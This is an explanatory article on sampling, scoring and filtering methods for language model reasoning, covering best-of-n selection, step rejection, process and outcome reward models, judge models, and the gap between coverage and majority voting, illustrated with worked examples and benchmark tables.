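# Sampling and filtering in language model reasoning: rejecting low-scoring drafts and regenerating them, and whether it reduces errors

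## What it means to sample, score and filter reasoning

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a complete text $x$ made of tokens $x_0, \dots, x_T$ is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

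$$p(x) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Because a language model samples its tokens at random, two runs on the same arithmetic problem usually produce different reasoning and sometimes different answers. Sampling and filtering methods use this variation without changing the model's weights. They have the model write several attempts at a problem or part of one, give each attempt a numerical score, and use the scores to decide which text to keep.

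The case for filtering starts from the conditioning in that formula. Once a model writes a mistaken line of reasoning, it stays in the text, and every later token depends on it. If each step of a solution is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and no mistake is later corrected, then all $t$ steps are right with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, a 100-step solution is entirely correct only 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from this formula and show that many models do worse than it predicts. They gave models a dictionary of words and integers and asked for a running total, turn after turn, while altering the record so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made at turn 100. This effect persisted in larger models but not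 in "thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer.

That escape doesn't seem to extend to harder problems. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models a failed solution and asked them to check it, then solve the problem afresh. On competition mathematics, most of the open-weight models lost around 10 to 20 points of accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B lost far more, falling for example from 51.9% to 17.5% on a hard subset of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models tested, lost at most about four points on any of the competitions. The two studies probably got different results because their tasks differ. Looking up a number and adding it is easy to redo correctly whatever came before, whereas a whole failed solution offers a wrong approach to copy. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that the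 new attempts resembled the failed ones in structure.

### The common loop

The *generator* is the language model that writes the reasoning. A *step* is a segment of that reasoning, cut at a paragraph break or after a fixed number of tokens. A *draft* is a whole solution or a single step that may still be discarded, and the *prefix* is the problem plus the steps already kept. A *scorer* is anything that gives a draft a number, such as a trained reward model, a second language model acting as judge, a suite of software tests, or the generator's probability for the text. A *verifier* is a scorer that decides whether a draft is kept.

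The generator produces a draft from the current prefix, the scorer gives it a number, and a rule keeps or discards it. The generator then continues from the prefix that the rule leaves, and the process repeats until a solution is finished or the budget runs out.

Methods differ in how much text the scorer sees at a time. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, picture every possible continuation of a problem as a tree, with the problem at the root and finished solutions as leaves. A method that scores whole solutions has to generate each one in full, including those that went wrong in the second line. Scoring each step instead lets a method prune branches early, but it may prune every branch that leads to a correct solution, and more computation on the remaining branches can't then reach one.

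Steps are also harder to judge than answers. A step matters for its effect on *recoverability*, the probability that the generator reaches a correct answer when it continues from a given prefix. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, estimated recoverability by restarting the generator many times from successive points in one solution. It fell from 0.891 to 0.188, but no single step showed a drop large enough to distinguish from sampling noise, so a solution can get worse without any one step being clearly at fault.

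Methods also differ in whether the generator makes its drafts in parallel or one after another. Parallel drafts are independent, so an error in one can't carry over to the others, but they often repeat the same reasoning. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) grouped solutions to 2024 AIME problems by meaning and found about 1.2 distinct lines of reasoning among two drafts and only about 2.5 among 32. Sequential drafts can build on earlier work, but they can also get stuck. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tracked sequential runs over 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark. Within four rounds, 53.8% of the runs had entered a set of answers that kept them from exploring others. Adding a second model lowered the rate at which runs got stuck by 21.2 percentage points on average.

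The last choice is the rule for accepting drafts. Keeping the best of a batch always returns something, even when the whole batch is bad. Keeping only drafts above a threshold can reject all of them, so the method needs a fallback, such as taking the best of the failures or backing up a step. A third kind of rule accepts drafts at random in proportion to their scores, so a draft scored 0.2 is accepted one time in five. This keeps some variety among the solutions. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compared the last two rules for single steps on a set of mathematics problems. A strict threshold gave the most accurate individual solutions, while random acceptance did better when many solutions were combined by a weighted vote.

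### One problem, three methods

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school word problems. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat? A correct solution has three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Suppose that in three tries out of ten, the generator writes 8 × 12 = 80 at the second step, then correctly divides 80 by 16 and answers 5. Suppose also that each step takes 20 tokens, and that the scores below come from a reasonable but imperfect scorer.

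**Best-of-n** samples *n* complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. With *n* = 4, three drafts might correctly end in 6, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one might incorrectly end in 5, with a score of 0.2. The method returns the draft scored 0.9, after generating 240 tokens in total, and discards the faulty draft without repairing it. If the scorer had given the faulty draft 0.95, the method would have returned 5, even though the other three drafts were correct.

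**Step rejection** works inside a single solution. The first step scores 0.95 and is kept. The second step, which gives 80 cookies, scores 0.1. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the program deletes the step and the generator tries again from the same prefix, which is the problem plus "8 dozen". This time it writes 96, which passes, and it goes on to the third step. The total is 80 tokens. With random acceptance instead of a threshold, the faulty step would have had a one in ten chance of being kept. Redrawing works here because the generator makes this mistake on only 30% of draws, so the chance of three mistakes in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7%. A generator that had learned in training that a dozen is ten would write 80 on nearly every draw, and rejection would use more tokens while rarely reaching 96.

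**Revision under an acceptance rule** starts from a complete solution, here the faulty one. A program picks a random point, cuts the text there, and has the generator rewrite everything after the cut. If the cut falls in the third step, the 80 stays and the rewrite probably ends in 5 again. If it falls at the start of the second step, the rewrite has a good chance of containing 96. The program then accepts the new version or restores the old one, with a probability that depends on how the two compare, and picks another point. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a version that compares the two texts using the generator's own probabilities, so it needs no separate scorer. If the first cut leads to a correct solution, the total is 100 tokens. Further rounds use more tokens, and some may replace a correct solution with a wrong one.

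All three methods remove the rejected text from the generator's context before it generates a replacement, unless the rejection comes too late to remove it.

### Accuracy, coverage and cost

*Accuracy* is the share of problems on which the final answer is correct. It ignores the reasoning, so a draft that reaches the correct answer of 6 by writing 80 ÷ 16 = 6 counts as right. *Coverage* is the probability that at least one of *n* drafts is correct. For independent drafts, each correct with probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^n$, so a problem that the generator solves one time in ten has a coverage of 57% with eight drafts. If a rule returns one of the drafts, its accuracy can't exceed coverage, and with a poor scorer it can be far lower.

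*Majority voting* samples several solutions and returns the most frequent final answer, so it needs no scorer. Hariri and colleagues prefer the name "plurality voting" because the winner may have fewer than half the votes. Voting fails on the one-in-ten problem whenever a wrong answer appears more often than the right one, even if coverage is high.

Gains in accuracy are easy to misread, because ten points mean something different at 50% than at 85%. *Relative error reduction* gives the share of the original errors that a method removes. If accuracy rises from $a_0$ to $a_1$, it is

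$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

Xiong and colleagues raised the average accuracy of the model Qwen3-14B on five sets of competition problems from 54.5% to 64.6% by rejecting reasoning steps and sampling new ones. The error rate fell from 45.5% to 35.4%, so the method removed 22% of the errors. If the starting accuracy had been 85%, the same 10.1-point gain would have removed two thirds of the errors.

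*Token use* is the number of tokens generated, including those in rejected drafts, divided by the number in a single ordinary pass. In the cookie example it is 4 for best-of-4 and 1.33 for step rejection. For Qwen3-14B, it was 1.21 for step rejection and 8.11 for majority voting over eight solutions. Majority voting reached 62.4% accuracy, which removed 17% of the errors. The measure leaves out the scorer's own computing, so it can make a method look more efficient than it is. Uscidda and colleagues do not count calls to their verifier, although it has seven billion parameters and their smallest generator has one billion.

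### Self-criticism and training on filtered drafts

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own work differs from filtering because the faulty draft stays in the model's context while it writes the new one. In the procedure of Bilal and colleagues, one model under three different prompts extends a solution, writes a critique of it, and writes a corrected version. The procedure repeats these steps four times for each of eight solutions, then takes a majority vote. With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the 500-problem benchmark MATH500 reached 58.0%, against 29.6% for best-of-8 with a trained reward model, which is 40% fewer errors. Both methods start with eight drafts, but as the algorithm is written, refinement calls the generator 104 times per problem and best-of-8 calls it eight times. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, refinement scored lower than best-of-8 on two of the five benchmarks.

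Rewriting can lower accuracy when there is no vote at the end. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers repeatedly, its accuracy declined, while majority voting over independent solutions from the same model improved steadily. Telling models that the earlier draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy in most of the tests, so for models like these, labelling a draft as bad does not have the same effect as deleting it.

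Filtered drafts can also serve as training data. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample many attempts, discard the failures and train the model on the rest. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, applied this to a model that repairs software, which raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4%. When they also kept the failed attempts, but had a critic model mark the faulty steps so that training would not reinforce them, the gain grew to 3.7%. This kind of training changes the weights once, and the resulting model can answer in a single pass, whereas filtering at answering time leaves the weights unchanged and must be repeated for every question.

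### Origins

Two papers from OpenAI set the pattern, though their scores are now out of date. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to predict whether a solution to a GSM8K problem was correct, sampled 100 solutions per test problem from a generator based on GPT-3, and returned the one ranked highest. A generator with 6 billion parameters plus a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters working alone. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) scored individual steps instead. They collected 800,000 human judgements of single steps, trained a scorer on them, and multiplied its step probabilities to rank complete solutions. Picking the top-ranked solution solved 78.2% of a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark. They used the step scores only to choose among finished solutions. Using such scores to steer a solution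 while the generator is still writing it came later, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The terminology is still loose. Lightman and colleagues call search over complete solutions "rejection sampling", a term that in statistics means drawing a candidate, accepting it with a probability set by its score, and drawing again after a rejection.

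## How a draft gets its score

A score of 0.9 may mean that a program passed nine of its ten tests, that a trained model puts the chance of a correct final answer at 90%, or that a judge model gives "yes" a probability of 90% after writing a critique. A filtering rule treats these scores the same way, although they measure different things and can be wrong in different ways.

### Scorers that need no training

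Software tests run a program on cases with known results and give a pass or fail for each case, or the share of cases passed. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every inference follows from the rules. Tests miss faults in cases they don't cover, and a checker will accept a valid proof of a statement that mistranslates the original question. Neither can assess ordinary prose, which is how most models write their reasoning.

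The generator's own confidence is also available without training. A program adds up the log-probabilities that the generator gave to the tokens of a draft. The sum falls as drafts get longer, so programs often divide it by the number of tokens $T$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

A score based on the generator's own probabilities measures how expected the text is, not whether it is true. A generator that had learned that a dozen is ten would give "8 dozen = 80" a high score.

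### Outcome and process reward models

An *outcome reward model* reads a problem and a complete solution and returns one number between 0 and 1. To train it, developers sample solutions to problems with known answers and set a label $y$ to 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then adjust a language model with a single numerical output $f(x)$ to make the cross-entropy loss small:

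$$-\left[\,y\log f(x) + (1-y)\log(1-f(x))\,\right].$$

The output approximates the probability that the answer is right. The model reads all the reasoning but learns only from how it ended.

A *process reward model* (PRM) takes the problem and the steps so far and returns a score for the latest step. Developers train it with the same loss, averaged over steps, and usually leave out the steps after the first wrong one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* that this assumes every step after a wrong one is also wrong. In the cookie problem, developers would train a PRM on "8 dozen" as a right step and "80 cookies" as a wrong one, and leave out the third step.

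Step labels come from three sources. Human markers can judge each step, which is slow and expensive. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 such judgements for the PRM800K dataset. A second language model can mark the steps instead, but the labels will include its mistakes. A program can also cut the solution after each step, have a generator finish it several times, and count how many continuations reach the right answer. The step's "soft" label is the share of continuations that succeed, and its "hard" label is 1 if any succeeds and 0 otherwise.

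Labels from continuations measure whether the generator can still reach the right answer after a step, not whether the step is correct. A continuation may correct the error 8 × 12 = 80, and the wrong step then gets a hard label of 1. On difficult problems, a correct step can get a 0. If the generator succeeds from a correct step only one time in ten, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the step is labeled wrong.

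### What the Qwen team learned

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares the three sources of labels. The team trained PRMs with seven billion parameters on each kind of label, then measured their best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven mathematics and science benchmarks, and their performance on ProcessBench, which was introduced in a paper of the same name (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, and the scorer must find the first wrong step in each or report that there is none. The result is the harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2ab/(a+b)$, of the accuracy $a$ on flawed solutions and the accuracy $b$ on flawless ones, so a scorer that approves nearly everything gets a low F1. One PRM recognised 95% of the flawless solutions to the olympiad-level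 Omni-MATH problems but found only 4% of the errors, for an F1 of 7.7.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (older public set, Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen team's set) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model (Qwen team's set) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human markers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

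Apart from the older set, the two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The best-of-8 order deserves little weight, because the scores span only 1.6 points and every scorer did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. The result that needs explaining is that the scorers differ greatly in finding errors but little in choosing answers.

The Qwen team attributes this to generators often reaching right answers by wrong reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, annotators found faulty steps in 5.1% of those to GSM8K problems and 43.4% of those to Omni-MATH problems. Best-of-n counts such a draft as a success, so a PRM isn't penalized for missing the faulty step and may do worse if catching it means rejecting a right answer. The test therefore favors lenient PRMs. Some published PRMs also appear to score mainly the answer. For four of them, the final step, which usually contains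 the answer, received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions.

Best-of-n hardly measures a scorer's skill at finding errors, as the team's two largest scorers show most clearly. In best-of-8, the team's 72-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) reached 69.3%, removing 9% of the errors left by majority voting. Its outcome reward model of the same size reached 68.9%, removing 8%. On ProcessBench, which tests error-finding, the PRM scored 78.3 and the outcome model scored 38.9. This skill should matter more to methods that reject steps before there is any answer to judge.

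To get better labels cheaply, the team kept a training solution only if the first error located using the continuations was at the same step as the one identified by a judge model. This filter discarded half of a set of three million solutions and raised the F1 of a PRM trained on hard labels from 40.2 to 66.5. With soft labels, the F1 rose only to 49.3. The team attributes this to soft labels marking down correct steps merely because the problem is hard. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids step labels by distilling a language model's own judgements into a scorer. This scorer beat a judge-model baseline on ProcessBench by 8 to 14 points of F1, depending on the problem set.

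### Combining step scores

Best-of-n requires one score per solution, so a program has to combine the scores of the individual steps. Common choices are the product, the minimum and the score of the last step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for process reward models (PRMs) trained as yes-or-no classifiers and the minimum for other PRMs, while *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last score.

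The best way to combine step scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Scores learned from continuations instead estimate the chance of reaching the correct final answer. If these scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95 for successive steps, the solution is very probably right, yet the product is 0.33 and the minimum is 0.5. The Qwen team found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on continuations, and the product or minimum for those trained on human or judge labels. Lee and colleagues found little difference between the methods. With solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-16 accuracy was 64.9% for both the minimum and the product and 64.2% for the last score.

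Scoring a solution by its lowest step score penalises long solutions, because one false alarm is enough to reject a correct solution. If a scorer accepts each correct step 98% of the time, independently of the others, a flawless solution of $T$ steps passes with probability $0.98^T$, which is 90% for five steps, 82% for ten and 36% for fifty. Real false alarms probably cluster, since a scorer that misjudges one step is likely to misjudge the next, and this would make the penalty smaller.

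Multiplying the step scores penalises longer solutions even when there are no false alarms. Fifty sound steps scored 0.98 each give a product of 0.36, while four such steps and one faulty step scored 0.5 give 0.46, so the faulty solution ranks higher. In this example, the sound solution would rank higher under either the minimum step score or the geometric mean, which is the $T$-th root of the product for a solution with $T$ steps.

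In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) took 32 solutions to each problem, deleted one step from one of them, rescored it and checked whether the selected solution changed. The selection changed more often when solutions were ranked by the product of their step scores than by the geometric mean. This held for all 14 combinations of seven scorers and two benchmarks, with an average difference of 9.6 percentage points. The choice of rule had a much smaller effect on the number of correct answers. With the Qwen team's 7B PRM and undamaged solutions, the two rules picked different solutions for 216 of 500 MATH problems, but ranking by the product gave 372 correct answers and ranking by the geometric mean gave 369.

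### Judges that write a critique first

A judge model receives the problem and the draft, writes out a critique, and then gives a verdict. Any capable language model can do this if prompted, but training helps. Lee and colleagues had the model QwQ-32B write critiques of solutions with known labels, discarded those that reached the wrong verdict, and trained smaller models to write the rest. The score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the point where the verdict falls:

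$$\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}.$$

An outcome judge gives a single verdict on the answer. A step judge checks the steps in order, stops at the first one it marks as wrong, and then gives an overall verdict. The draft's score was averaged over 10 or 16 critiques because one critique may catch an error that another misses.

### Four scorers in 14 domains

Earlier studies compared these scorers mostly on mathematics and with different underlying models. Lee and colleagues trained all four types from the same base models: an outcome classifier, a step classifier (the ordinary PRM), an outcome judge and a step judge. For mathematics they used the human labels in PRM800K. In best-of-n selection on GSM8K and MATH, the step classifier beat the outcome classifier, and the smaller outcome classifier lost to majority voting. Both judges beat both classifiers, and the outcome judge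 did slightly better than the step judge. Step-level scoring therefore had an advantage in mathematics only among the classifiers, which don't write critiques.

They then used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 domains from law to engineering. The training set held about 84,000 solutions, with steps labelled by Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test questions. Every column after the first uses 16 drafts, and the step classifier gives each draft the score of its lowest-scoring step.

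| Generator | One draft | Majority vote | Outcome classifier | Step classifier | Outcome judge | Step judge | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
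| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The outcome judge gave the highest accuracy with every generator. On average it raised accuracy from 53.2% to 69.2%, which removed 34% of the errors. The other three scorers each removed about 26%, and majority voting removed 13%. Lee and colleagues call the step judge uncompetitive, which is a little harsh because it trailed the outcome classifier by only about a point on average with eight drafts and matched it with 16. All the scorers fell well short of coverage, so many questions had a correct draft that none of them picked. The outcome judge also took roughly a hundred times as long per solution as either classifier.

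Lee and colleagues give two reasons for the weakness of step scoring outside mathematics. The first is that long reasoning can include mistakes that the model later corrects, and a PRM trained to treat everything after an error as wrong will reject such solutions. They tested this on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. Step scorers did particularly badly at predicting that these answers were right, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones. Outcome scorers did better. Their performance dropped when the researchers swapped in reasoning from other solutions, so they were not simply recognising answers.

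The Qwen team used what appears to be the same set, 521 solutions out of 3,400, but applied the opposite criterion to Lee and colleagues, counting a scorer as successful if it found the wrong step. Most PRMs failed that test too. Lee and colleagues' criterion is more suitable if the goal is right answers, and the Qwen team's if the goal is sound reasoning. Not every one of these solutions is a recovery, since a wrong step can also be irrelevant to the answer or be cancelled out by another.

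Lee and colleagues also prove that the expected squared error of a PRM's log-score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome scorer's stays bounded. The proof assumes that each step adds some error and that errors at distant steps are uncorrelated. It also assumes that an outcome scorer's error doesn't vary more as solutions lengthen, so part of the contrast is a premise of the proof. The data support the contrast for the step judge, whose advantage over majority voting shrank in domains with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), but the correlation for the step classifier was only −0.06.

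Their second reason is noisy labels. When they randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the step classifier deteriorated sharply but the step judge did not. Outside mathematics, however, the step judge had few long examples to train on, because critiques that didn't match the labels were discarded, and a critique of a long solution rarely matches the label at every step. Only 28% of the step judge's critiques were kept, compared with 51% of the outcome judge's.

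Attempts to fix these causes helped only slightly. Relabelling steps with a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, raised the step classifier's best-of-16 accuracy by 1.0 point and the step judge's by 0.6. Loosening the rule for discarding critiques also raised the step judge's accuracy by 0.6 points. The step judge had trailed the outcome judge by 5.8 points in that experiment, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

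### Thinking traces

Self-correction is a bigger problem with reasoning models, which write a long *thinking trace* full of false starts and second thoughts before the tidy solution that the user sees. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the Qwen team's 72B PRM to score traces that DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model had written for the same 1,000 problems. The two sets of scores overlapped heavily, but they separated more clearly when the PRM scored only the final solutions. This test compared source models, not right and wrong traces, so it is indirect evidence about catching errors.

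In a second experiment, Zou and colleagues used PRM scores to select training data. Four PRMs each chose 1,000 traces out of 59,000, and a 14B model was fine-tuned on each selection. The model trained on the choices of Math-Shepherd, the oldest PRM, scored 67.8% on MATH500, slightly below the 68.4% from a random selection. Training on the 72B PRM's choices gave 77.0%, or 77.8% when the PRM scored only the final solutions, and training on a set chosen by people gave 78.8%. To address this, Zou and colleagues trained a PRM on traces and final solutions together. It rewards steps that resemble the final solution, that follow from the previous step, and that GPT-4o rates as sound. They report an average gain of 6.3% in best-of-n selection.

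A scorer can also use later steps to judge earlier ones. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a PRM that writes an analysis of each step after reading the later steps and its own earlier judgements. In their tests, access to later steps reduced the share of solutions in which the PRM located the first error incorrectly from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalising detours that turned out to be useful. Best-of-n scores complete drafts, so the later steps are already available. A method that rejects single steps would have to generate the rest of the solution before scoring the current step, which would lose much of the computation saved by rejecting early.

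### Current standings

ProcessBench tests only whether a scorer can find the first error. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to find out which kinds of error scorers miss. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to include specific faults, such as redundant steps, circular logic, missing conditions or confident false statements. A smaller group contains alternative correct solutions, which a scorer should accept. The benchmark has 6,216 items in nine categories, and its score combines F1 on wrong steps with F1 on correct ones. Human testers scored 83.8, against 68.8 for the best of the 25 models in the original study.

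| Scorer | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| GPRM-14B | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| GenPRM-7B, which writes an analysis first | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 | 47.0 |

These figures come from the Qwen, PRMBench and GPRM papers. The GPRM paper, from November 2026, has the newest results, but its ProcessBench comparison omits the Qwen team's 72B PRM, which scores higher than GPRM. The table is most useful for comparing specialised scorers. A small general reasoning model from 2024 has the highest ProcessBench score in the table, so current frontier models would probably score even higher.

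Many PRMs are trained on the same PRM800K solutions that PRMBench reuses, so their scores on it need a further check. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore excludes such models from its PRMBench comparison. GPRM uses PRM800K in its second training stage, but the 4B version scored 72.9 before that stage and gained one point from it, so overlap can't explain much of its lead.

The category scores show a limit of correctness labels. The Qwen team's 72B PRM scored 78.6 on confident false statements but 50.4 on redundant steps, where humans scored 80.2. A redundant step isn't wrong, so training on correctness doesn't teach a scorer to mark it down. Both benchmarks cover only mathematics, as do most PRMs. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, lists only two open PRMs trained exclusively on other subjects.

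### Scores with a learned reliability

An ordinary PRM gives no sign of how far to trust its score. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, address this with BetaPRM, which outputs two numbers for each step: an estimated probability of success $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which is higher when the estimate is more reliable. Together they define a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve over possible success rates, with standard deviation

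$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

A score of 0.8 with $\kappa = 4$ has a standard deviation of 0.18. With $\kappa = 99$ it is 0.04.

The training labels come from 16 continuations per step. A standard PRM learns to reproduce the share that succeeded, even though another 16 might give a different share. BetaPRM learns a distribution that makes the observed number of successes probable, and an extra penalty discourages high concentration when its estimate misses the observed share. This accounts for random variation among the sampled continuations. But if continuations reliably reach the right answer despite a wrong step, BetaPRM would learn to confidently give that step a high score.

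Li and colleagues tested this approach on mathematics problems with images, choosing among 16 solutions to each problem and penalising those with many uncertain steps. Across four base models for the scorer, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a standard process reward model (PRM). In the best case, it rose from 33.3% to 36.7%, which removed 5% of the errors. The scorer detected wrong steps about as well as the standard PRM did, so the gain came from ranking solutions better.

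A second method uses the reliability estimate to decide when to stop sampling. It generates solutions in batches and stops once the top solution's pessimistic score is higher than every other solution's optimistic score. Until then, it takes a promising alternative, cuts it at a low-scoring or uncertain step, and generates new continuations from there. Compared with always drawing 16 complete solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. A version that relied only on a standard PRM's scores used even fewer tokens but was less accurate on all four benchmarks.

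## Choosing the best of several complete answers

Best-of-*n* uses a scorer only after the generator has finished writing. The *n* drafts differ only if the sampling temperature, which controls how often the generator departs from its most probable token, is above zero. If $s(x, y_i)$ is the score of draft $y_i$ for the problem $x$, the program returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{1\le i\le n} s(x, y_i).$$

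For this to work, at least one draft has to be correct, and the scorer has to put a correct draft on top. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct draft exists}) \times P(\text{it is selected} \mid \text{it exists}).$$

The chance that at least one draft is correct depends only on the generator and the number of drafts. The chance of then selecting a correct one depends mostly on the scorer. If the generator never solves a problem, a better scorer won't help. Generating more drafts also helps little when the scorer keeps picking the same wrong answer.

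### How often a correct draft exists

Coverage is the chance that at least one of $n$ drafts is right. If each draft independently has a probability $p$ of being right, coverage is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 20%, coverage is 20% with one draft, 67% with five and 99% with 20.

Coverage on a real set of problems grows more slowly, because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose a generator solves half the problems 40% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is still 20%, but its coverage is 46% with five drafts and 50%, the maximum, with 20. Extra drafts add little on problems the generator has already solved.

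Iyengar measured this effect using samples released with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling. They include 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved the average problem 27% of the time. If the problems were equally hard, ten drafts would give 96% coverage. Measured coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

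"Almost never" still leaves some chance, and with enough drafts coverage reached 98%. *Large Language Monkeys* found that coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude, often by a similar amount for each tenfold increase. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace this pattern to the spread of success rates across problems. On any one problem, the chance that every draft fails shrinks exponentially. A benchmark, however, contains many problems with tiny success rates, and these make up most of what is still unsolved. If the density of problems with success rate $p$ is about $c\,p^{\alpha-1}$ when $p$ is small, the share still unsolved after *n* drafts is roughly

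$$\int_0^\infty c\,p^{\alpha-1}e^{-np}\,dp = c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a constant here. With $\alpha = 1/2$, cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes a hundred times as many drafts.

Drawing some of the drafts from a second model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, and both models solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing their drafts added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 expected if their failures had been independent. Failures also overlap in software repair, where 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in public code, all failed to resolve the same 26 of its 500 issues.

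Coverage also counts lucky guesses. On a question with six options, eight random guesses include the correct answer 77% of the time. High coverage on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a generator can solve the problems, and a selector may have fewer soundly reasoned answers to choose from than the figure suggests.

### The gap between coverage and voting

On the same Llama samples, majority voting stayed near 43% while coverage climbed to 98%. Voting levels off because, as *n* grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the generator gives it. Once the most probable answer has a clear lead, the vote returns that answer and further drafts don't change the result.

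When a generator reaches the right answer 20% of the time, voting over enough drafts is almost always right if the errors are spread across 40 other answers at 2% each, but almost always wrong if one wrong answer turns up 30% of the time. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, voting raised accuracy from 27% to about 43%, which removed 22% of the errors without any scorer. A scorer has to remove more errors than that to be worth the extra computation.

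*Large Language Monkeys* reports that the performance of reward models also levelled off beyond several hundred samples. But on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software issues where a program could check the answers, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The extra attempts removed 48% of the failures and beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%. This result depends on having tests that recognise a correct repair.

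Without such tests, the outcome depends on the upper end of the score range. Let $G_c$ be the distribution of scores among correct drafts, and $H(s)$ the share of all drafts that score below $s$. Iyengar shows that best-of-*n* succeeds with probability

$$P_n = n\,p\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim G_c}\!\left[H(s)^{\,n-1}\right].$$

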